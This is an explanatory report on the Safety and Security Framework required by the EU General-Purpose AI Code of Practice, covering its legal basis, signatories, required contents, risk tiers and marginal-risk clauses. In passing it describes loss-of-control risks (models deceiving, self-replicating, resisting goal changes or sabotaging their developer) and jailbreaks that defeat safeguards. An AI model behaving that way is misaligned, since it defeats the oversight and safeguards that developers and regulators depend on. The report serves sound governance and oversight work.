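# The Safety and Security Framework Required by the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

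## The law behind the duty and the companies it covers

A Safety and Security Framework is a document in which a developer of the most advanced AI models describes how it will find, judge and reduce the gravest risks those models create, and when it would hold a model back. The duty to write one comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code supports the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and binds every company within its scope. The Act states the relevant duties in a few lines, and the Code's chapter on safety and security explains in about 40 pages how to meet them. Companies send the finished Framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.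 A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its name.

### Which models count

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. The heaviest duties apply to a small subset, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the companies that build on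 the model and their customers).

That definition can't be applied by simple measurement, so Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that training consists of. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold. It put the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all at 10^23, an indicative figure that comes from the Commission's guidelines and does not appear in the Act.

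The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold, and may have to, because the legal definition is relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, while more models cross a fixed threshold as training gets cheaper. A provider whose model meets the test, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and one of the Code's deadlines for the Framework runs from that notice.

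Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act.

### Four duties and four risks

Every provider of a general-purpose model owes the duties of Article 53, chiefly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four more:

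- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), so as to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources.
- It must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
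- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

None of these four duties includes a written framework. The closest text in the Act is recital 114, part of the explanatory preamble, which gives risk-management policies as one example of how a provider might continuously assess systemic risks. The Code builds the Framework on that limited basis and cites Articles 55(1) and 56(5) and recitals 110, 114 and 115 as its legal grounds.

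Article 55 also leaves open which systemic risks a provider must look for. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, settled this with a list of four "specified systemic risks" that every Signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) must assess:

- CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance because it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors.
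- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters name deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as possible origins.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.
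- Harmful manipulation: a model enables the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must cover at least the risks on the list. They must also search for others across the five areas in the Act's definition, drawing on examples that range from major accidents and public mental health to concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. A risk they find counts as systemic only if it fits the Act's definition, so a harm that any weak model could cause just as well should not count.

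### The Code and its drafters

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice, which turn the duties in Articles 53 and 55 into concrete commitments. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. No such standard existed when the duties began.

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair and vice-chair the working groups that drafted the Code. They took comments from nearly a thousand participants and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The legislators wanted codes ready by 2 May 2025, but the final text came ten weeks late. Three of the working groups wrote the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner,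 chaired the group on technical mitigation. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. The vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern Article 53, so they are relevant to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety chapter is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, although adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as stated in the Code's objectives.

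### When the rules apply

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the Future of Life Institute's reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes that year as a grace period for providers to work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and those models include every example that CSET gave. The later date probably helps the big developers little, because a Framework covers a company's models together. A company that has released even one new model with systemic risk since August 2025 already needs a Framework.

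The AI Office used its powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler's December 2026 analysis for the privacy association IAPP, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, all subjects of the safety chapter. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set, on copyright and training-data summaries, went to more than 30 companies. Such requests come before any formal proceedings.

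A few days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The amendment postpones rules for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models, although Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that many people describe it as a postponement. Its amending points go from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Articles 51 to 55 as first adopted, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the systemic-risk duties keep their original timetable.

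Article 56(6), which bears on the Code, did change. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Under the earlier version, the Commission and the Board made that assessment together, and the Commission could then approve a code and give it general validity across the Union through an implementing act (a binding measure that applies a law in detail). In July 2025, CSET still expected the Commission to approve the Code this way. The new wording has no approval step, so the Code rests on the published assessment.

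### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 Signatories of the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

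The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026 and now has 21. Eight of the original names no longer appear, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, is new. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. The removals hardly affect the Framework duty, since none of the eight is known for training large models. Many of the 21 companies now listed probably do not need a Framework either, because the safety chapter applies only to providers with a model in the systemic-risk class. Perhaps half a dozen companies need one.

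Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not listed as signatories either. All three companies remain subject to Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market. The Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep their application of the Code consistent.

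### From company policy to Commitment 1

The companies themselves began the practice of writing such frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safety measures for more capable models. ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, had helped develop the approach and urged other developers to adopt it. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI signed in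 Seoul and later signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta had made the same promises in Seoul, so its refusal to sign the Code in 2025 was hardly a rejection of written frameworks in general.

Samwald and colleagues open their chapter with the practice they inherited. In Commitment 1, Signatories undertake to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Framework, meaning one at the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond accepted best practice. It is meant to outline how the company keeps the systemic risks from its models acceptable. Most of the chapter's substance is in the nine commitments that follow, all of which connect to the Framework.

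| Commitment | What the Signatory undertakes | Connection to the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create, apply, update and notify the Framework | Measures 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 2 | Identify systemic risks | Opens the full risk assessment under Measure 1.2 |
| 3 | Analyse each risk through evaluations, modelling and estimates | Supplies the evidence for that assessment |
| 4 | Decide whether risks are acceptable and whether to proceed | The Framework contains the criteria |
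| 5 | Apply safety mitigations to the model's behaviour and access | The Framework outlines what each risk tier calls for |
| 6 | Protect the model against theft and leaks | The Framework outlines what each risk tier calls for |
| 7 | Send the AI Office a Model Report, the separate report on one model, by release | Justifies the decision to proceed with that model |
| 8 | Allocate responsibility, resources and a healthy risk culture | The Framework describes who is responsible |
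| 9 | Track and report serious incidents | An incident can force an early reassessment of the Framework |
| 10 | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries | A summary of the Framework may have to be public |

A company therefore cannot finish its Framework without first settling matters that the Code covers elsewhere, especially the acceptance criteria in Commitment 4 and the division of responsibility in Commitment 8. The division of responsibility has caused enough doubt that the European Commission published a legal analysis on 28 October 2026. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* concentrates on Measure 8.1, under which a provider must allocate four roles (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), and includes a detailed checklist for drafting that part of the Framework.

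## What the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1 lists, in about one page, everything a Framework must contain. The company must take into account every model it is developing, selling or using, including powerful models that only its own staff can access. The Framework's main reader is the AI Office, but employees are readers too. Samwald and colleagues' signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who communicate the Framework clearly to staff and anonymous surveys showing that staff understand it.

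| Item in Measure 1.1 | What the Signatory must write | What a reader should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Second paragraph | A high-level description of the processes and measures, in place or planned, for assessing and mitigating systemic risk | How the company looks for risks, measures them and reduces them |
| Point 1 | The trigger points for lighter evaluations, with reasons | When the company tests a model between full assessments, and why then |
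| Point 2(a) | The acceptance criteria, including the risk tiers, with reasons | Which findings would make a risk unacceptable |
| Point 2(b) | The mitigations that each tier calls for | What safeguards the company will need as its models improve |
| Point 2(c) | Estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, with assumptions and uncertainties | How long the company thinks it has to prepare |
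| Point 2(d) | Whether, and by what process, outside actors influence decisions to proceed | Whether anyone outside the company has a say |
| Point 3 | How the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk | Who must act, who checks and who reports to the board |
| Point 4 | How the company updates the Framework and confirms a new version | Whose approval a change requires |

### Description and justification

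The general description is the broadest and least specific item. The requirement sets no length, format or headings, and "high-level" leaves each company to decide how much detail is enough. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the effect of such latitude in one area. Companies evaluate and report biological risks with different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office struggles to compare them. Frameworks are probably even harder to compare, because the drafters specified their contents in far less detail than those of Model Reports.

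The description covers measures "implemented and planned", so a company may include a safeguard that it hasn't built yet. A good Framework will show which safeguards exist today, because otherwise nobody can check later whether the company followed it.

Signatories must justify their trigger points, acceptance criteria and forecasts, but they need only describe the mitigations at each tier, the role of outsiders, the allocation of responsibility and the update process. A reader therefore learns why the company considers a certain level of capability dangerous, but may have to wait for the Model Report to learn why the safeguards are good enough.

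*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office lacks this kind of reasoning. According to the paper, companies decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For Signatories, the paper overstates the problem with the meaning of "safe", because the acceptance criteria more or less define it and point 2(a) obliges Signatories to justify that definition. The paper seems right about when to stop testing, because trigger points determine when tests take place and no item on the list covers when a company has tested enough.

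### Influence from outside the company

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Point 2(d) requires the Framework to state whether input from external actors, "including governments", influences decisions to proceed with the model's development, release on the market or use and, if so, by what process. This requirement does not cover the results of independent external evaluations, which other provisions address.

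Because point 2(d) uses the word "whether", a company could seemingly satisfy it by stating, truthfully, that no outside actor influences its decisions. The rule that the Framework be state of the art does not seem to make outside influence mandatory, because the Code requires outside involvement explicitly elsewhere. It requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions, and obliges companies to consider relevant information from the AI Office and its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts when identifying risks. A company that excludes outsiders from its final decisions must still consider that information.

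A company may find it hard to say truthfully that external actors have no influence on its decisions. The glossary defines "independent external" as free of the company's control and of financial, operational or management dependence on it, but point 2(d) says only "external actors". On a natural reading, that includes a large customer, a cloud partner or an investor with a contractual say over releases, as well as a ministry that asks for a delay. An investor with a seat on the board is a harder case, since the board is part of the company.

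In each Model Report, the company must also state whether input from external actors informed its decision on that model, and the Code refers back to point 2(d) there. The AI Office can then compare the two documents, which is probably more useful than the original statement. Suppose a Framework rules out government influence, but a Model Report a year later reveals that the company waited for a government's consent before release. The company would have to explain the difference.

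Public statements so far give little idea of what companies write under this item. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* lists "external expert input" among the things its frameworks help turn into practical decisions, and mentions work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. It does not specify whether such input can change a release decision, though the full Framework may. The question could soon matter more. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. A company that hosted such a team might find it hard to maintain that outside input has no influence.

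### Who holds the four responsibilities

Point 3 requires a description of how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and Commitment 8 supplies the detail. Measure 8.1 has four responsibilities and several levels of the organisation across which to spread them: the board in its supervisory role or another suitable independent body, the executives, the operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external auditors. It also includes a model allocation. A company that adopts it, as appropriate for its risks, benefits from a presumption that it has fulfilled the measure:

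- **Oversight** means supervising the company's risk processes. In the model allocation this falls to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more independent bodies.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It falls to executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it down to operational managers.
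- **Support and monitoring** means helping with the risk processes, checking them and conducting risk assessments. It falls to at least one executive, for instance a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create the risk.
- **Assurance** means giving the board grounds to believe that the processes are adequate. It falls to someone such as the head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or its equivalent in support and outside auditors as appropriate.

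The scheme resembles the internal auditors' "three lines" model, familiar in banking, in which the business owns its risks, a separate function monitors them, and audit checks both. It prevents a head of research from handing all responsibility for risk to a safety team, and someone who needs the launch to succeed from assessing its risks.

A well-written entry should show which post holds each responsibility and whether one person holds two that ought to be separate. The Code doesn't require names, so job titles are probably enough. None of the four responsibilities is expressly the power to decide whether a model goes ahead, although ownership comes closest. A company could therefore describe all four correctly and still leave it unclear who approves a release, unless its general description of the acceptance process makes this clear. The Model Report must explain how the company made the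 decision, but that explanation comes afterwards.

The European Commission's legal analysis of Measure 8.1 uses the normal methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, their place among related rules and their purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. On that approach, a chief risk officer with no staff and no access to the models would hardly satisfy Measure 8.1, even if the Framework described the post perfectly. Measure 8.2 supports this conclusion because it requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to whoever holds a responsibility.

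The analysis draws on best practices from other safety-critical industries to recommend priorities for each of the three measures in Commitment 8, along with the checklist for Measure 8.1. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance, so a drafter would be unwise to ignore these recommendations. But they are not binding, and Measure 8.1 lets each company allocate responsibilities in a way that suits its governance structure.

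That freedom matters to companies that are organized differently. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with existing processes and ideas of responsibility. The conflict would be sharpest at a company where one executive runs both research and safety. Such a company could keep its arrangement, but it would lose the presumption and would have to show in some other way that its allocation is adequate. At smaller companies, a single board member can take on oversight, and the model allocation doesn't expressly bar the monitoring executive from other duties.

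### How the Framework differs from the Model Report

A company has one Framework for all its models and normally one Model Report for each model. It may combine several models in a single report if its risk process for one can't be understood without the others. The company sets its rules in advance in the Framework and records the results of applying them in the Model Report.

For cyber offence, for example, the Framework would define the capability at which the risk enters a higher tier and outline the safeguards the company needs once a model reaches it. The Model Report would give the model's results on every relevant cyber evaluation and explain how the testers ran and scored each one. It would include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view. It would also describe the safeguards in place and their limitations,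 and give the company's detailed case that the risk is acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold.

Although the Framework mainly covers future work and the Model Report past work, the Framework also covers existing measures, and the Model Report includes a high-level account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. The Model Report depends on the Framework because a company needs acceptance criteria to justify going ahead with a model, and it defines those criteria in the Framework. Small companies may give less detail in the Model Report to match their capacity, but Measure 1.1 doesn't include this concession for the Framework.

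Company titles can obscure the distinction between these documents. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The document is also the framework that OpenAI must have under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The public therefore has a summary for checking OpenAI against Measure 1.1, while the AI Office is entitled to the full text.

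### METR's example Framework

Since companies don't have to publish their Frameworks in full, the most useful specimen is an invented one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 13 August 2025, speaks in the voice of a hypothetical developer and mixes sample language with placeholders. METR put it in the public domain, so any company may copy it. METR revised the document on 18 November 2025, mainly to take in SB 53, and added a key that traces each passage to its origin. The possible origins are points 1 to 4 of Measure 1.1 or the AI Act, the general description in Measure 1.1, SB 53, and none of these. Chapter by chapter, the key implies roughly this division:

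| Chapter of the November version | Sections | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment and mitigation process | Timing; identification; tiers; analysis; acceptance; similarly safe or safer models; timelines to higher tiers | Points 1, 2(a) and 2(c); general description |
| 2. Safety and security mitigations | Safety; security | Point 2(b); general description |
| 3. Standards for model evaluations | Teams; resources; choice of evaluations; rigour | General description |
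| 4. Post-market monitoring | Methods; independent external evaluators | General description |
| 5. Model reports | Contents; updates; internal use risk reports | Added by METR, or SB 53 |
| 6. Risk responsibility | Defining responsibilities; resources; risk culture; incident readiness | Point 3 for the definitions; the rest mostly added |
| 7. Transparency | Record keeping; public documentation | Added by METR, or SB 53 |
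| 8. Updating the framework | Assessment triggers; assessment contents; changelog | Point 4 |

METR's additions also appear in the earlier chapters, because it counts its example methods for risk assessment and mitigation as its own additions. It includes best practices because Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, which has to go beyond them. The August version had the same eight chapters as the November one. In November, METR gave risk tiers their own section, removed the separate section on the effectiveness of mitigations, and added sections on the changelog and internal use.

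The Code doesn't list what belongs in the general description, so METR had to interpret it. METR concluded that the description must cover Commitments 2 to 6. The glossary defines systemic risk assessment by reference to Commitments 2 to 4, and METR placed the mitigations in Commitments 5 and 6. That placement is doubtful, because the glossary's systemic risk mitigations also include "governance mitigations" under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10, which would bring reporting, incident handling and transparency into the description. In METR's favour, the "systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" in Measure 1.2 runs only from Commitment 2 to Commitment 6. The wider reading fits the definition better. The choice of reading makes no difference to a company that follows the whole example, but a company that cut chapters 5 and 7 as optional would be taking a risk.

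METR's August entry for cyber offence illustrates how much detail point 2(b) might involve. A model reaches the sample tier when it can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber functions, monitor for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. METR cautions that the Code prescribes none of these tiers or safeguards and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

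METR leaves some of the hardest parts to the company. For trigger points, it proposes an evaluation at each doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training, among other moments, but it gives only a bracketed instruction to add the justification that point 1 requires. The August entry for harmful manipulation likewise opens with a note that the developer should define a measurable tier. METR's CBRN tier covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR reasoned that radiological weapons would cause relatively few deaths and that no model could remove the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. Those arguments are sensible, but the specified risk in the Code includes all four kinds of weapon, so a Signatory that adopted the tier would have to defend the omission to the AI Office.

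Neither version has a heading for outside influence under point 2(d). The August summary mentions only that independent external assessment "may inform decisions", which is the one kind of input that point 2(d) excludes. The safeguards for models that can automate AI research are more relevant. Before using such a model internally, METR's imaginary developer must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities, and a third-party organisation should approve it. A real company with such a rule would have to describe it under point 2(d), because the rule gives an outside organisation influence through a defined process.

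In August METR said only that the example did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. In November it went further, saying it did not believe that the example was state of the art or that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. By that assessment, a Signatory that only filled in the blanks would fall short of Commitment 1.

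## Risk tiers, acceptance criteria and marginal-risk clauses

The acceptance criteria constrain a company more than anything else on the Measure 1.1 list, because it can't go ahead with a model that fails them. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a limit on acceptable risk, such as a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack or a cap on damage in euros. Each company sets its own limit, and Measure 4.1 governs how it does so.

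### What counts as a tier

For each systemic risk it identifies, a company normally defines systemic risk tiers, the levels a model reaches as it becomes more dangerous. It must define them by what a model can do, and may also use the model's propensities (what the model tends to do), estimates of risk or other suitable metrics. So a model that can plan a cyberattack but reliably refuses to do so still belongs in the tier for models that can. The company considers the refusals later, when it assesses whether its safeguards make the risk at that tier acceptable.

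Capability is a convenient basis for risk tiers because a company can test it before anyone is harmed. But it is an imperfect measure of risk, since the same model can probably do more damage with a hundred million users than with a hundred. Measure 3.4 already requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, in any format from a verbal score such as "moderate" to a range of percentages and euros. A company could build those estimates into its tiers, which would then be closer to risk but harder to test.

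Tiers must also be measurable, and those in existing company policies often are not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable quantitative or qualitative condition behind them. METR's example Framework shows why the problem is hard. Its tier for AI research is testable because a model reaches it by completing, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. Its CBRN tier covers models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Nobody can test this directly, so METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it matches Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on biological benchmarks. This makes the tier measurable, but it rests more on caution than on evidence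 about weapons, because the developers of those three models had only assumed, as a precaution, that their models might have crossed such a line.

Finally, at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches its top tier has to write a new one. METR applies this rule to its CBRN tier, noting that a company whose model has already reached that tier needs a second one, perhaps for models that raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. The condition refers to "the model", but one Framework covers all of a company's models, so in practice the unreached tier has to lie beyond the most capable of them.

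A Signatory may use other acceptance criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four specified ones. For harm to users' mental health, for example, it might set a maximum rate of dangerous replies in a standard test. Harmful manipulation, for which METR left the tier blank, is one of the four, so a Signatory must base its tiers for that risk on a measurable capability, such as how far a model shifts people's opinions compared with a skilled human persuader.

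After defining its tiers, the company must describe how it will use them to judge each risk and the overall systemic risk, and justify how that use "ensures" that both are acceptable. The overall judgement is less developed, because Measure 4.1 contains no method for combining risks. A model might sit just below the top tier for both cyber offence and loss of control. Each result could look tolerable on its own, but the combination would mean that the model may be able to break into computer systems and may be inclined to do so without instructions.

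### An invented cyber tier

The following entry and the company behind it are invented. The company's testers have built a simulated corporate network and a twelve-step attack on it, from the first intrusion to full control of the servers.

| Part of the entry | Invented text | Requirement it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The model completes the whole attack without human help in at least 50% of attempts | Defined by capability, and measurable |
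| Tier 2 | The model does the same while a professional security team defends the network | At least one tier not yet reached |
| Justification | At tier 1, people without hacking skills could mount attacks that now need a trained team | Measure 1.1, point 2(a) |
| Safety margin | A model counts as having reached a tier unless the tests rule it out | Measure 4.1 |
| Mitigations at tier 1 | Protection of the weights against criminal groups; identity checks for advanced cyber functions; monitoring for misuse; refusal training and filters | Measure 1.1, point 2(b) |
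| Mitigations at tier 2 | Protection of the weights against state attackers; access only for vetted security organisations | Measure 1.1, point 2(b) |

The testers run a new model ten times and it completes the attack three times. The 30% success rate is below the 50% threshold, but ten attempts are too few to show that the model's true rate is also below it. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 7% to about 65% and so includes the threshold. The lower end is the success rate at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times in 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten attempts, or about 17%.

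Measure 4.1 requires the company to include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must account for uncertainty in the sources of the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the test; in the assessment itself, including tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability; and in the safeguards, which users may circumvent. The measure prescribes no formula or confidence level and doesn't mention sample size, but a ten-run test is plainly an uncertain assessment. The company therefore has two defensible choices: to treat the model as having reached tier 1 and apply the mitigations, or to keep testing.

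The interval narrows quickly at first as attempts are added. With ten attempts, only a score of zero or one would put the whole interval below the 50% threshold. Nine successes in 30 attempts, the same 30% rate, would give an interval of about 15% to 49%, just below the threshold. Thirty successes in 100 would narrow it to between 21% and 40%.

Even the larger test reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Suppose that in earlier assessments, outside experts with better tools obtained success rates up to 15 percentage points higher than the company's own testers had. Adding 15 points to the upper end of 40% gives 55%, which is again above the 50% threshold. The company could respond by giving its testers those tools and repeating the test, but it couldn't fairly rely on the measured 30% being below 50%. Its Model Report must include details of the margin it used, so the AI Office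 can check both the rule and the calculation.

The 50% threshold is questionable, because being easy to measure doesn't make it the point at which the risk becomes serious. METR uses the same reliability level in its cyber tiers, but an attacker who can try again doesn't need a model that works half the time. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and the company could argue that this makes low success rates much less useful to criminals. Point 2(a) requires it to make an argument of this kind.

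### From tier to mitigation

Companies have to decide for themselves which mitigations each risk tier needs. Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives examples of safety mitigations, such as filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages, but doesn't assign them to capability levels. The mitigations must be robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

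The order in which a company applies its safeguards matters as much as which ones it chooses. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so the invented company needs its protection against criminal groups before it trains a model that might reach tier 1. The identity checks can wait until release. If the company wanted to publish the weights, most of its tier 1 safeguards would fail, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model not to refuse. Measure 5.1 requires companies to take their release strategy into account, so a developer of open models probably needs different safeguards, with much more emphasis on what goes into the training data.

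The second cyber tier in METR's November 2025 version illustrates the escalation. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert 40 hours; the threshold for the tier below is eight hours. Before development begins, the company needs security against sophisticated state attackers and must disclose the projected capabilities to government cybersecurity agencies. Before internal use, it must restrict the unprotected model to highly vetted teams and run it in sandboxes isolated from its production systems. Before release, it must put in place background checks on users and quotas low enough to prevent a sustained campaign of attacks. The company presumes that it should not publish the weights.

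Companies have far fewer mitigations to list for loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* judged mitigations for that risk "vastly underdeveloped" and found that providers typically describe open research directions, which don't satisfy point 2(b) very well. A company that doesn't know which safeguards would make a tier acceptable can candidly say only that it would have to stop at that tier until it found out.

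### Marginal-risk clauses

Several companies have reserved the right to consider their competitors' models, as well as their own model's capabilities, when they judge its risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline the developer chooses. The baseline can be human performance, the state of the world in 2023 or the developer's own previous model. A marginal-risk clause uses other developers' models as the baseline, so a dangerous capability matters less once a rival offers it with weaker safeguards.

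In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred to this idea: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The table gives the three best-known clauses as they stood in October 2025, when the brief appeared.

| Document | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions it accepts |
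|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Another developer has passed, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, its own included, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
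| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Adjust its safeguards in that area | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm; public acknowledgement; safeguards still stronger than the other developer's; information shared to prove it |
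| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | For example, a model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security | Adjust its recommended security levels | None in the clause itself |

Anthropic reasoned that in such a situation "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind went further in one respect, writing that its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". This casts doubt on unilateral safeguards even before a competitor has done anything wrong.

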